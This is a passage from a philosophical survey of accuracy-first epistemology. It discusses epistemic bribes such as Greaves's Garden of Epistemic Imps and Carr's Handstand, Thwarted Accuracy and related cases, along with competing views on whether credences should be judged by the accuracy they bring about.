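Berker's strangest example has this feature. A man concludes that a woman loves him by pulling the petals off a daisy. He is a poor judge of the outside world but superb at introspection. Whenever he forms a belief, he simultaneously forms a series of true beliefs about it. He believes that he has the belief, that he formed it by picking petals and that he did so on a sunny Saturday afternoon. He forms a similar series about each of those beliefs, and another about each belief in those series. If each series contains n beliefs, he gains n + n² + n³ true beliefs, or 1,110 if n is 10.

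The example needs a small change before it applies to credences, because merely having more opinions doesn't improve a person's Brier score. Suppose that without the daisy he would have had a credence of 0.5 in each of the 1,110 propositions about his own mind, for a total penalty of 277.5. Becoming certain that the woman loves him can add at most 1 to his penalty. Restricting the theory to his present credences doesn't avoid the problem, since he has all of them at once.

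### The epistemic imps

Most of the later debate about credences concerns a case from Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), which Konek and Levinstein work through in detail. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing in plain view in front of her. Ten more children are in a nearby summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a few minutes. These children can read Emily's mind. If her credence that the first child is there is y, each of the ten will come out with a chance of 1 − y/2. That chance is 1/2 if she is certain that the child is there, and 1 if she is certain that no child is there.

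Emily knows all this, so whatever value y takes, she can set her other ten credences equal to the resulting chance. Her penalty for the first child, who really is there, is (1 − y)². When a credence matches the chance p of an event, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which here is (1 − y/2)(y/2) for each of the other children. Her total expected penalty is therefore

(1 − y)² + 10 × (1 − y/2)(y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

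This rises all the way from y = 0 to y = 1.

| Credence that the first child is there | Chance that each other child comes out | Brier penalty, first child | Expected Brier penalty, other ten | Total Brier | Total log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 6.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 2.48 | 2.49 | 6.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 6.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.29 | 4.29 |
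| 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 4.16 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | infinite |

On the Brier score, then, following the evidence is the worst thing Emily can do and denying what she sees is the best. Greaves calls the arrangement an epistemic bribe. Accepting it is not a gamble, because Emily's total penalty is certain either way. If she follows her evidence, each of her ten credences of 0.5 will be 0.5 away from the truth whether or not the child in question comes out, so the total will be 2.5. If she denies that the first child is there, the total will be 1. A cautious person who considers only the worst outcome therefore has as much reason to take the bribe as someone who maximises expected accuracy.

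Denying the first child's presence lowers Emily's total penalty only if there are enough other children. A credence of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, so four of them have the same total penalty as one complete mistake. With four children in the summerhouse instead of ten, the total is 1 for every value of y, and with three or fewer it is lowest when Emily is certain of the child she sees. Giving more weight to the first child only changes the number required. If mistakes about that child counted three times as much, ten other children would no longer be enough to make complete denial the best option, but thirteen would.

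Under the log score, complete denial carries an infinite penalty, so Emily can't take the whole bribe. She can still take most of it, because her best credence in the child she can see is about 0.06, with an expected penalty of about 4.2, compared with 6.9 for following the evidence. Lowering her credence only slightly, from 1 to 0.9, no longer helps and makes her expected penalty a little worse. Choosing the log score therefore doesn't rule out bribes, and Konek and Levinstein add that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which taking a bribe leads to the most accuracy.

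In the grant case, the scientist accepts a false belief now in return for true ones later, whereas in Imps, Emily's accurate credences about the ten children belong to the same credal state as her denial. Only the children's appearance on the grass comes later. To exclude the bribe, a consequentialist therefore has to ignore the effect of Emily's credence on the facts, because ignoring its effect on her later opinions isn't enough.

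Greaves concludes that accuracy-first epistemology, at least, can't capture the ordinary idea of epistemic rationality. Accuracy-firsters have replied very differently. Pettigrew accepts the bribe, Joyce denies that Emily's new credence would really be a credence, and Konek and Levinstein approve of what she does but condemn the state she ends up in.

### Accepting the bribe

In a 2018 chapter, Pettigrew accepts that accuracy-first epistemology permits such trade-offs. He defends an error theory about the intuition that they are irrational, arguing that the intuition is mistaken and explaining why people have it anyway. According to Sylvan, Pettigrew also offers empirical evidence for this explanation.

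Habit might explain why people criticise Emily. Outside philosophers' examples, a person who ignores what is in front of her almost always becomes less accurate. People therefore have good reason to teach one another to respect evidence, and to criticise anyone who doesn't, without first calculating the effects on her other opinions. This habit would lead them to criticise Emily too, even though ignoring the evidence would not make her less accurate overall.

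Julia Driver has suggested a related reply. She distinguishes the norms that determine which beliefs are objectively justified, which permit trade-offs, from the norms that people should use when deciding what to believe. She models this on Peter Railton's defence of consequentialism in ethics, which relies on the paradox of hedonism, the observation that people who constantly pursue their own pleasure tend to get less of it. Sylvan finds the suggestion refreshing but asks whether anything in epistemology corresponds to the paradox. For a parallel, Driver would need to show that people who constantly pursue accuracy tend to end up less accurate. Imps is not an example of this, because Emily would achieve more accuracy by pursuing it directly.

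An error theorist also has to be selective about which intuitions to reject. Joyce's later defence of strict propriety, which Pettigrew has supported, relies on judgements about which credences the evidence requires. If intuitions about what evidence requires are unreliable in general, that defence loses its basis. Pettigrew could answer that they are reliable wherever a person's credence has no effect on the facts, as with the toss of a coin, and go wrong only when someone offers a bribe. This is consistent, but it assumes that we should follow evidence only because doing so leads to accuracy. Someone who thinks that Emily must believe her eyes whatever the consequences will not accept this.

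Pettigrew also has a positive argument for accepting the bribe. According to Sylvan, Pettigrew claims that epistemic rationality can have normative significance only if it permits trade-offs. This claim has some appeal. If rationality matters because accuracy does, it is hard to say what Emily gains by being rational when that makes her less accurate. Sylvan instead treats rationality as a way of respecting accuracy. On this account, rationality can matter even when it leads to less accuracy, much as keeping a promise can matter even when breaking it would lead other people to keep more of theirs.

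### Credences for using

Joyce holds that credences are "for using, not for choosing". People use a credence to estimate truth values, set prices for bets and decide what to do. Suppose Emily has somehow taken the bribe and now has to walk across the lawn. She would still prefer to act as though the child were there, and would walk around him. In Joyce's view, this makes her credence of 0 a sham, because she has adopted it for its effects and doesn't want to rely on it.

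Joyce turns this into a test by borrowing ratifiability from decision theory, where a choice is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one will make it. To apply the test to a credal state, we imagine a time before Emily adopts it and suppose that she will. If another state has higher expected accuracy on that supposition, it would be irrational for her to have the first one.

Suppose Emily will have credence 0 in the first child and 1 in the other ten. All eleven children will then be on the grass. Her credences will have a penalty of 1, while credence 1 in all eleven would have a penalty of 0, so the bribed state fails the test. Now suppose she will have credence 1 in the first child and 0.5 in each of the others. Each of the ten will then come out with a chance of 0.5. Her expected penalty will be 2.5, and no other credences would have a lower one given those chances,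 so this state passes. A state passes if no other credences would do better with the children behaving as they will when Emily is in that state. It doesn't have to be the most accurate state she could bring about.

One of Kevin Dorst's two objections concerns people who aren't sure what their own credences are. Someone might be disposed to treat a bet on rain as fair at odds corresponding to a credence of one third, without being certain that she has that disposition. Suppose she has credence 0.9 that her credence in rain is one third, and she is right. The penalty for this opinion about herself is 0.01. Given that she is in this state, an otherwise identical state in which she was certain of her own credence would have no penalty for that opinion. Her actual state therefore fails Joyce's test, even though it is genuine and she may rely on her credence in rain whenever she decides whether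 to take a coat.

Joyce could limit the test to people who know exactly what their credences are. Konek and Levinstein assume this about Emily when they discuss Imps. The assumption is harmless when describing a single case, but limiting the test this way would exclude most people, and Joyce would need another way to distinguish those people's genuine credences from sham ones.

Dorst's other objection concerns the programme's purpose, which for Joyce in 1998 was to defend probabilism without relying on what credences lead people to do. If credences are judged by the uses they support, the Dutch book argument already shows what is wrong with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, so Dorst asks why we would also need an argument about accuracy. Joyce has a partial answer, since one of the uses he mentions is estimating truth values, and an estimate can be good or bad even if nobody bets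 on it. But he can't treat the practical uses as irrelevant, because his explanation of why Emily's credence is a sham depends on her unwillingness to act on it.

Dorst proposes a theory with two levels. At the first, a person is epistemically rational if and only if her credences conform to her evidence. Arguments about accuracy are used only at the second level, to explain why evidential support has the structure it does. For example, it has to obey the probability axioms because otherwise it would not be the best possible guide to truth. Emily's evidence supports certainty that the child is there, so she should be certain, and the children's mind-reading makes no difference. To bribe someone on this theory, one would have to connect the facts about what evidence supports to the behaviour of some children, which Dorst doubts anyone could do. He admits that the theory doesn't explain why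 people should conform to their evidence, which the consequentialists had hoped to explain.

### A good act and a bad state

Konek and Levinstein rely on their distinction between the value of adopting a credence and the value of having it. If Emily cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is her best option, and 1 + 3y − 1.5y² is the right formula for working this out. But they count her as epistemically rational only if she has no reason to prefer another credal state to the one she is in.

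Showing that she has such a reason is harder than it looks. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she has credence 0 in the first child and 1 in each of the others. By those credences, her own state has an expected penalty of 0, while certainty that all eleven children are there has an expected penalty of 1. She would therefore be content with her state. Strict propriety guarantees this, however badly her credences fit her evidence.

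Konek and Levinstein therefore appeal to Deference to Chance, their principle that estimates should follow known chances. Emily's evidence still settles that the chance of the first child being there is 1. Her best estimate of her own state's inaccuracy is then 1, and her best estimate of the inaccuracy of being certain that all eleven children are there is 0. She ought to prefer the second state, so she is irrational to be in the first. They reach the same verdict when she only partly denies that the first child is there. If her credence in the first child is 0.8 and her credence in each of the others is 0.6, she ought to prefer a state that differs only in being certain of the first child. Among the states in which her credences in the other children match the chances, only the one in which she is certain of the first child gives her no reason to prefer a different state.

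If Emily moved from the bribed state to the one she ought to prefer, half the summerhouse children would probably stay inside, and she would end up less accurate. Konek and Levinstein accept this. They compare her to someone with strong evidence that his partner is cheating. It may be practically rational for him to make himself believe otherwise, if he can, but the belief would be epistemically irrational. They also accept that Emily faces a kind of rational dilemma, because she can't both take the bribe and be in the state she ought to prefer. But they think the conflict is between practical and epistemic rationality, not within epistemic rationality.

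They also doubt that theorists of rationality should assess acts of adopting credences at all. Suppose Emily can adopt a given credence through either of two mental processes. If she uses the first, the children respond to her credence as before. If she uses the second, each child has a 0.5 chance of coming out whatever she believes. Adopting credence 0 that the first child is there then produces a great deal of accuracy through the first process and very little through the second, so the accuracy the act would produce depends on which process she uses. Theorists can still assess how well the resulting credal state fits the facts, whichever process she used.

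Pettigrew argues that this reply fails. His view that rationality matters only if it permits trade-offs suggests one reason to be dissatisfied with the reply. In the example of the cheating partner, the comforting belief brings benefits like peace of mind, which are easy to set aside as practical. But Emily gains accuracy, which Konek and Levinstein themselves call the fundamental epistemic good. They have to say that accuracy gives her a practical reason when she achieves it by influencing the children and an epistemic reason when she achieves it by fitting her opinions to the facts. They try to justify this division with Anscombe's idea of direction of fit. Someone who doubts that it can be justified this way may reasonably find the charge of irrationality weak, since Emily has more of the only thing that makes credences good.

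Konek and Levinstein's Deference to Chance applies to Emily because she remains certain of the chances even after denying what she sees. They acknowledge that one could easily design a bribe that rewards her for inaccurate credences about the chances themselves, and that the principle would then give the wrong result. They reply that they offer it only for cases like the ones they discuss. They could still criticise her under their definition of irrationality, which covers anyone who ought to prefer another state given her evidence. But then the evidence determines what she ought to prefer, and comparing states by accuracy adds little to Dorst's simpler requirement that credences conform to evidence.

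### Which readings the bribe damages

Imps is most damaging to the consequentialist version of the teleological reading. If credences are means to the greatest total accuracy, Emily should deny that the child is there. Versions that appeal to functions are also at risk. If the function of a person's cognitive system were simply to keep her total penalty low, a system that kept Emily from noticing the child would be working well. A more specific function, such as making each credence respond to the evidence for that proposition, avoids this result.

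Littlejohn defends a teleological view about knowledge that relies on aims and functions but is meant to avoid trade-offs. Sylvan questions whether such a view is possible, because an aim is by definition something to be brought about. Sylvan is right about aims in general, but Owens considers the aim of holding a particular belief only if it is true, and an aim that specific gives Emily no reason to take the bribe. Teleologists who appeal only to such specific aims avoid the objection, but they also lose the argument for probabilism.

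Imps doesn't refute the constitutive reading as long as the norm applies to each credence separately. If the norm requires credence 1 in truths and 0 in falsehoods, Emily breaks it ten times by believing her eyes, once for each credence of 0.5, and only once by taking the bribe. That would favour the bribe if the norm required people to minimise their violations, but a norm needn't work that way. Someone who breaks one promise to avoid breaking ten others has still done what the norm of promising forbids. Similarly, Emily's certainty that the lawn is empty violates the norm even if it makes her opinion about the summerhouse accurate. A constitutive norm that required the greatest total accuracy would be as vulnerable to Imps as consequentialism is.

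Emily's case is no objection to the evaluative reading. On this reading, her credences would be more accurate if she took the bribe, with a penalty of 1 rather than 2.5, but it doesn't follow that she should or shouldn't take it. A geographer can likewise admit that digging a new bay to match a map made the map more accurate, without recommending this as a way to make maps. But the accuracy ranking alone gives no reason to call Emily irrational if she takes the bribe. Anyone who criticises her has to appeal to her evidence or to some duty she has neglected.

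## Cases where a credence affects its own truth

In the Garden of Epistemic Imps, Emily's credence about one child affected whether ten others came out to play. A credence can also affect the truth of the proposition it concerns. Carr mentions an episode of the television comedy *Arrested Development* in which an actor auditions to play a frightened prison inmate. If he expects to fail, he'll be genuinely frightened and more likely to get the part. William James was interested in the opposite case, in which people succeed because they are sure they will.

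Both are examples of act-state dependence, in which the credence a person adopts affects, or is evidence about, what is true. The dependence need not be causal. Suppose that a thing's being cool just consists in a certain trendsetter believing it to be cool. Her belief then makes the thing cool without causing it to be. The dominance argument for probabilism leaves such cases out. It assumes that the weather stays the same when someone with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain moves to 0.5 in each.

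### Leap, Promotion and Thwarted Accuracy

Hilary Greaves devised a case called Leap, which Konek and Levinstein work through with the Brier score. Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, so much so that his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If that credence is y, he has a chance y of a penalty of (1 − y)² and a chance 1 − y of a penalty of y². His expected penalty is

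y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y)

This expected penalty is 0 if y is 0 or 1, and it is highest, at 0.25, if y is 0.5. So Bob can guarantee himself a perfect score by becoming certain that he will succeed or certain that he will fail. The same two credences are best under the log score, whose expected penalty is 0.69 at y = 0.5 and falls to 0 at either extreme.

Carr's Handstand case has the same structure but lower stakes. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that only self-doubt could stop you from doing a handstand, and that your chance of succeeding will equal your credence that you will.

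Greaves's Promotion reverses the dependence. Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she is too poor an actor to fake it. If her credence that she will be promoted is y, her chance of promotion is 1 − y. Her expected penalty is

(1 − y)(1 − y)² + y × y² = 1 − 3y + 3y²

which is lowest at y = 0.5.

| Credence | Chance in Leap | Expected penalty in Leap | Chance in Promotion | Expected penalty in Promotion |
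|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A credence of 0.5 has the same expected penalty in both cases, but it is Bob's worst option and Alice's best. Greaves thought 0.5 was clearly the rational credence for Alice, since no other credence would match her chance of promotion. She felt torn about Bob, because any credence would match his chance of success, but only an extreme one would match the truth.

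Unlike the previous two cases, Thwarted Accuracy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, gives you a reason to be incoherent. A mind-reader controls whether a proposition X is true. If you have the incoherent credences 0.8 in X and 0.1 in not-X, he makes X true. Otherwise, he works against you, making X false if your credence in it is above 0.5 and true if it is 0.5 or lower.

The credences of 0.8 and 0.1 violate the probability axioms because they add up to 0.9. But since X will be true, their penalty is only 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Suppose instead that you have coherent credences of x in X and 1 − x in not-X. If x is above 0.5, X will be false and your penalty will be 2x², which is more than 0.5. If x is 0.5 or lower, X will be true and your penalty will be 2(1 − x)², which reaches its minimum of 0.5 at x = 0.5. The best coherent credences therefore have ten times the penalty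 of these incoherent ones.

The usual dominance argument still applies to the incoherent credences of 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 are more accurate whether X is true (a penalty of 0.045 rather than 0.05) or false (1.445 rather than 1.45). But switching to them would cause the mind-reader to make X false, which would raise the penalty from 0.05 to 1.445.

### What the evidence supports

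You might want to do the handstand, which gives you a practical reason to be confident that you will. We can remove that reason by imagining that your credence determines which of two lights will come on, and that you don't care which. Becoming certain of either outcome would still give you a perfect accuracy score, but that leaves open whether your evidence supports certainty.

Carr supposes that, before the teacher spoke, your credence in success conditional on what she was about to tell you was 0.5. Conditionalization then requires a credence of 0.5 after she speaks, although only credences of 0 and 1 guarantee accuracy. To keep both conditionalization and the pursuit of accuracy, one could say that your earlier conditional credence was irrational and should have been 0 or 1.

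Carr gives three reasons for rejecting this. First, the teacher's information favours neither success nor failure, so a credence that also favours neither seems at least permissible. Second, it would be strange for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. Third, you might have good evidence, from past experience or from a neuroscientist who has studied your brain, that you tend to be uncertain in situations like this one.

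The evidence about yourself is the most persuasive consideration here, because it doesn't depend on any general principle about symmetry. If you have good reason to expect your credence will be 0.5, you have equally good reason to expect a 0.5 chance of success. Your evidence about the handstand would still support 0.5 even if, as a critic might object, this were only a prediction that you'll be irrational.

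A case from Berker, which Carr also discusses, separates evidence from accuracy more sharply. A patient knows that 80 per cent of people with her illness don't recover, but if she believed that she would recover, she would, and her belief would be true. Few people would say that she is epistemically required to form this belief, even if she has practical reasons to.

### Three quantities called expected accuracy

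Greaves and Wallace proved that conditionalization maximizes expected accuracy. Carr explains that the Handstand case only seems to be a counterexample, because philosophers have used "expected accuracy" for three different quantities and the theorem concerns only one of them.

Let c be your current credences, p the credences you are considering, and I(p, w) the penalty for p in world w. Each quantity below is an expected penalty, so a lower number means higher expected accuracy.

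The evidential version treats adopting p as a piece of evidence. It weights each world by your credence in that world conditional on your adopting p:

Σ c(w | you adopt p) × I(p, w)

The causal version asks what adopting p would bring about. Following David Lewis, it divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each of which is a full account of how the facts depend on what you do. If k is such a hypothesis and w(k, p) is the world that would result from adopting p if k were true, the expected penalty is

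Σ c(k) × I(p, w(k, p))

The classic theorems use a simpler formula, which ignores the effects of adopting p altogether:

Σ c(w) × I(p, w)

Suppose that in Handstand you can choose only between credences of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that your current credence in success is 0.5. On the evidential version, you are sure to succeed if you adopt credence 1 and sure to fail if you adopt credence 0, so both have an expected penalty of zero. The causal version has two dependency hypotheses, which differ only in whether you would succeed with credence 0.5. On both, you would succeed with credence 1 and fail with credence 0. The classic version treats success as 50 per cent likely, whatever credence you are considering.

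| Credence considered | Evidential expected penalty | Causal expected penalty | Classic expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Only the classic calculation favours the credence that conditionalization requires. The evidential and causal calculations agree here because your credence both affects your success and is evidence about it. They can disagree when the connection is only evidential. Suppose a mild fever makes people gloomy and makes them cough the next day. A woman's gloomy credence that she'll cough tomorrow is evidence that she will, but it doesn't cause the cough. Only the evidential calculation includes this connection, so the causal one gives the same result as the classic one.

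Carr argues that the classic quantity cannot be the expected accuracy of a person's credences. If you know the value of something, your expectation of it should equal that value. In Handstand, you know that if you adopt credence 1, your penalty will be 0. But the classic formula gives credence 1 an expected penalty of 0.5.

The formula can naturally be read as measuring how well a forecast would do if it had no influence on the outcome, but not as a guide to which credence to adopt. Suppose someone has written "certain to succeed" on a card and sealed it in an envelope that you will never see. The card can't affect your confidence, so if you think success is 50 per cent likely, you should expect a penalty of 0.5 for what is written on it. Similarly, when developers score a language model's predictions of text that people have already written, the predictions can't affect the text.

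Replacing the classic quantity would also undermine the premises of the theorems, because the definition of a strictly proper measure relies on the classic sense of "expects". In the causal sense, someone with credence 0.7 in the handstand does not expect that credence to be the most accurate, because she knows that 0 or 1 would have been perfect. No accuracy measure is strictly proper in that sense. In the evidential sense, a person who is certain what her credences are gives probability 0 to having any others. Her credences conditional on adopting an alternative are then undefined, so she cannot compare the expected accuracy of her own credences with that of the alternative.

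### Two kinds of dominance

"Dominance" is ambiguous in the same way. In Joyce's argument for probabilism, p dominates q if I(p, w) is lower than I(q, w) in every possible world w, including worlds where the person has neither p nor q. Carr calls this nonconsequentialist dominance.

In ordinary decision theory, dominance is a relation between options. Adopting p dominates adopting q if, in every state of the world, adopting p would have a better outcome than adopting q. Carr calls this consequentialist dominance. The states must leave open which credences the person adopts, since otherwise she would have nothing to choose, but they must also settle how accurate each choice would be. Dependency hypotheses meet both conditions.

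In Handstand, adopting credence 1 dominates adopting 0.5 in the consequentialist sense, because the penalty for 1 is 0 on either dependency hypothesis, while the penalty for 0.5 is always 0.25. Nothing dominates 0.5 in the nonconsequentialist sense, since credence 1 does worse in any world where you fail. The two kinds of dominance conflict directly in Thwarted Accuracy. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate 0.8 and 0.1 in the nonconsequentialist sense, but adopting 0.8 and 0.1 dominates adopting any other credences in the consequentialist sense.

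In 2009 Joyce defended the rule against dominated credences on the grounds that credences are epistemically irrational if they necessarily score poorly. Carr points out that this is at least as good a reason to avoid consequentialist dominance, which takes into account what would happen if someone adopted the credences. Someone who adopts credence 0.5 in Handstand is certain to be less accurate than if she had adopted credence 1. If that isn't irrational, an accuracy-firster needs to explain why it is irrational to have credences that are less accurate than others only when we ignore the effects of adopting them.

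### Carr's dilemma

Accuracy-firsters therefore have to choose whether their rules should take account of the effects of adopting a credence. If the rules do, accuracy-firsters can say that rational people pursue accuracy, but they have to give up conditionalization in Handstand and probabilism in Thwarted Accuracy. If the rules ignore those effects, accuracy-firsters can keep both norms, but the rules will sometimes favour credences that a person knows will be less accurate than others she could have adopted, which makes it hard to see how following the rules could be a way of aiming at accuracy.

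Carr chooses the rules that ignore a credence's effects. In her view, rational belief adapts to the world rather than changing the world to suit itself, so she counts it as a merit that the classic formula leaves out what a credence would bring about. Others have treated such cases as a reason to give up probabilism, but Carr treats them as a reason to deny that rationality requires people to aim at true belief. The rules then lose their usual justification and need a new one.

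One might look for that justification in logic. A credence of 0.5 is a bad choice in Handstand only because of a contingent fact about handstands, whereas incoherent credences are less accurate than some alternative in every logically possible world. Carr replies that some dependence between credences and facts is itself a matter of logic. Suppose you have a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow your credence in rain will be 0.9. Tomorrow, being certain of whatever credence you then have would be more accurate than being unsure of it, regardless of any facts about the weather or psychology. Yet the classic formula, using today's credences, assigns an expected penalty of 0.5 to being certain that your credence is 0.9, and only 0.25 to having a credence of 0.5 that it is.

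The probability axioms allow someone to be certain that it is raining and certain that she doesn't believe it is. Joyce appealed to the absurdity of this combination when he argued that people should expect their own credences to be the most accurate. A defender of the classic rules could add a rule against every kind of inaccuracy that logic guarantees. That rule would make it irrational for anyone to doubt what her own credences are, but Carr thinks people can have good evidence that their introspection is unreliable.

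The dilemma is most serious for the teleological reading. If accuracy is an end, a person pursuing it should care what her credences will bring about. The constitutive reading faces a similar problem if its norm requires credence 1 in truths and 0 in falsehoods. In Handstand, you can be sure that either extreme credence will satisfy this norm and that 0.5 will violate it.

Ignoring the effects of credences is less of a problem for a defender of the evaluative reading. She never claimed that anyone was pursuing accuracy, so she can compare credences as if they had no effect on which propositions are true. But Thwarted Accuracy makes it harder for her to explain why a low rank should matter to the person whose credences have it. Someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.1 can agree that 0.85 and 0.15 rank higher in every possible world and still point out that she would be far less accurate if she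 had them.

### Incoherence as a requirement of rationality

An accuracy-firster could instead accept the consequences of counting a credence's effects on its own truth. In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie cites his 2013 argument that, on plausible accounts of epistemic value, maximizing that value sometimes requires incoherent credences. Carr illustrates the argument with Frustrating Handstand, a variant of her own case in which you will manage the handstand if and only if your credence that you will is 0.5 or lower.

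The most accurate option is to have credence 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. You will then succeed, with a penalty of 0.25 for the first credence and none for the second. The best coherent option, 0.5 in each, has a penalty of 0.5. The incoherence results from a simple dependence of success on confidence, whereas in Thwarted Accuracy someone has singled out a particular pair of incoherent credences for reward.

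Caie's own examples don't need a causal connection. Consider the sentence "It's not the case that Alice's credence that this sentence is true is at least 0.5." If her credence in it is 0.5, the sentence is false. Her most accurate option is therefore to have credence 0.5 in the sentence and 1 in its negation, with a penalty of 0.25. Any coherent pair has a penalty of at least 0.5. Caie holds that the connection between Alice's credence and the sentence's truth is necessary and that Alice can know of it without investigating the world, so it doesn't depend on a mind-reader or an odd fact about her psychology.

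If accuracy is something to be brought about, this argument is hard to resist. But the recommended credences are strange even apart from the axioms. In Frustrating Handstand, a person who knows that her credence in success is 0.5 can infer that she will succeed. Her credence of 0 in failure reflects this, but her credence of 0.5 in success doesn't. She keeps it at 0.5 only because raising it would make her fail. She would have good reason to pay much more than 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if she succeeds. Joyce's complaint about Emily, that her new credence is a sham because she wouldn't want to rely on it, seems to apply here too.

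Carr's criticism is more cautious. She grants that coherent credences are also unattractive in Frustrating Handstand, because they are unstable. Once you know what they are, you can work out whether you will succeed, and then you should change them. Since every option is flawed, she thinks the case doesn't settle whether rationality permits incoherence. In the original Handstand, however, uncertainty seems perfectly reasonable, and rules that count a credence's effects forbid it.

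According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that 0.8 and 0.1 are the only credences not ruled out as irrational in Thwarted Accuracy. They restrict the argument for probabilism to cases where a person's credences don't affect the facts. The restriction is mild, because someone's opinions about ancient history or tomorrow's weather seldom affect whether they are true. But it makes probabilism a good policy for most subjects rather than a condition that credences must meet simply because they are credences.

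Joyce's acceptance of credences 0.8 and 0.1 is hard to reconcile with his objection to the epistemic bribe. Emily's denial failed his test because other credences would do better given the facts that hold when she is in that state. When someone has credences of 0.8 and 0.1, X is true, and given that fact, credences of 1 and 0 would be perfect. If Joyce applies the test in the same way, 0.8 and 0.1 should fail it. To accept them, he would have to consider what would happen if the person actually switched to 1 and 0, which would make X false. But Emily's denial also passes that version of the test, since switching to an accurate opinion of the first child would keep some of the others indoors.

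### Expected accuracy without a value

Caie has since raised a more general problem with counting effects. He argues that credal consequentialism, his name for the view that people should adopt the credences they expect to be epistemically best, gives no useful results in most ordinary cases. He doesn't think the incoherence result decisively refutes the view. Consequentialism in ethics also has surprising implications, and it is hard to say when such an implication refutes a simple theory and when it is a discovery. If credal consequentialism gave sensible results in enough ordinary cases, one might accept its odd results in unusual ones.

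Someone might have opinions only about whether it is raining. To calculate the causal expected penalty of adopting credence 0.7 that it is raining, she needs to know how accurate that credence would be if she adopted it. In some possible worlds, it is raining but would stop if she adopted that credence. She has no opinions about what the weather depends on, so she can't distinguish these worlds from ordinary rainy ones, where her credence has no effect on the weather. The fact that it is raining therefore doesn't settle how accurate the credence would be, and its causal expected penalty is undefined.

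Adding opinions about what the weather depends on doesn't generally help her. She could also have any of infinitely many credences in each new proposition, and she would need opinions about what would happen if she adopted each of them. Caie argues that, except in unusual cases, there are more hypotheses about what would follow from her possible credences than possibilities her opinions distinguish. The sentence about Alice is an exception because her credence in it settles whether it is true.

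If infinitely many of an agent's options have no expected penalty, Caie sees no principled way to permit some and forbid others. Either all credences are permissible, or none are, or the theory doesn't apply to her. We would not ordinarily say any of these things about someone deciding how confident to be that it will rain.

The problem would disappear if she were certain that her opinions don't affect the weather. On Caie's definition, a credence of 0.999 wouldn't be enough, because even a small credence in a possibility that leaves the outcome open makes the sum undefined. A consequentialist could reasonably reply that an exact sum isn't necessary. The Brier penalty for credences in rain and in no rain is always between 0 and 2, so a possibility with a probability of 0.001 can change the comparison between two options by at most 0.002. If she otherwise thinks rain is 70 per cent likely,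 she can still conclude that adopting 0.7 is better than any coherent alternative more than about 0.03 away.

This reply gives only approximate requirements, and it works only with a measure that has a maximum penalty. The log score has no maximum, so even a very small credence in a strange dependence could outweigh everything else. The classic formula avoids the problem because it uses only her credence in rain. Caie's argument is therefore a further reason to accept Carr's choice, at least for anyone who wants exact norms.

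### Separating the state from the act

Another response to the dilemma is to use both sets of rules for different purposes. According to Carr, Joyce proposed this in a talk in 2013, using Newcomb's problem as an analogy. In that problem, you can take just a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. An accurate predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if she foresaw that you would leave the open one behind. Causal decision theorists say you should take both boxes, since your choice can't change what is in them. But if someone had offered you, before the prediction, a pill that would make you take only the closed box, it would have been rational to take the pill, even though leaving the thousand dollars behind would still be irrational. Similarly, adopting incoherent credences in Frustrating Handstand could be a good act that leads to a bad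 state.

Carr objects that the analogy fails for the original Handstand. If you adopt credence 1, your credences are coherent and perfectly accurate, so nothing is wrong with the state you end up in. The only possible complaint is that you got there by violating conditionalization, but the assessment of the act recommends that step, and one can't both recommend it and condemn it.

Konek and Levinstein avoid the contradiction because they find nothing wrong with credence 1. Whatever credence Bob has in Leap, he knows that it matches his chance of success, so he has no reason to prefer another, and they require nothing more for rationality. They conclude that any credence from 0 to 1 is rational for him. This fits Carr's judgement that uncertainty is reasonable in such cases, but it also allows Bob to violate conditionalization, which forbids him to become certain if his earlier conditional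 credence was 0.5.

They conclude that only 0.5 is rational in Promotion, but they don't get there by treating 0.5 as the target. Suppose Alice has credence 0.7 that she will be promoted. She knows that her chance is then 0.3, so her best estimate of her penalty is 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.37. For credence 0.5 the estimate is 0.25, and for credence 0.3 it is 0.21. She ought therefore to prefer 0.3. But if she adopted that credence, her chance would become 0.7, and she ought then to prefer 0.7. The comparison shows that her current credence is wrong, but it doesn't lead her to 0.5.

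Carr has a case that also tests this approach, although she uses it against the idea that credences should be close to the chances. If you adopt a credence of 0.79 in a certain proposition, its chance will be 0.79. If you adopt any other credence, the chance will be 0.5 higher or lower than that credence. On Konek and Levinstein's account, 0.79 is the only rational credence. Carr says that this setup gives you no reason to think your evidence supports 0.79. They could reply that your evidence does support it once you have that credence and know that you do. This is true, but nothing in your evidence favours 0.79 before then, so the reply explains why you may keep that credence but not why you should adopt it.

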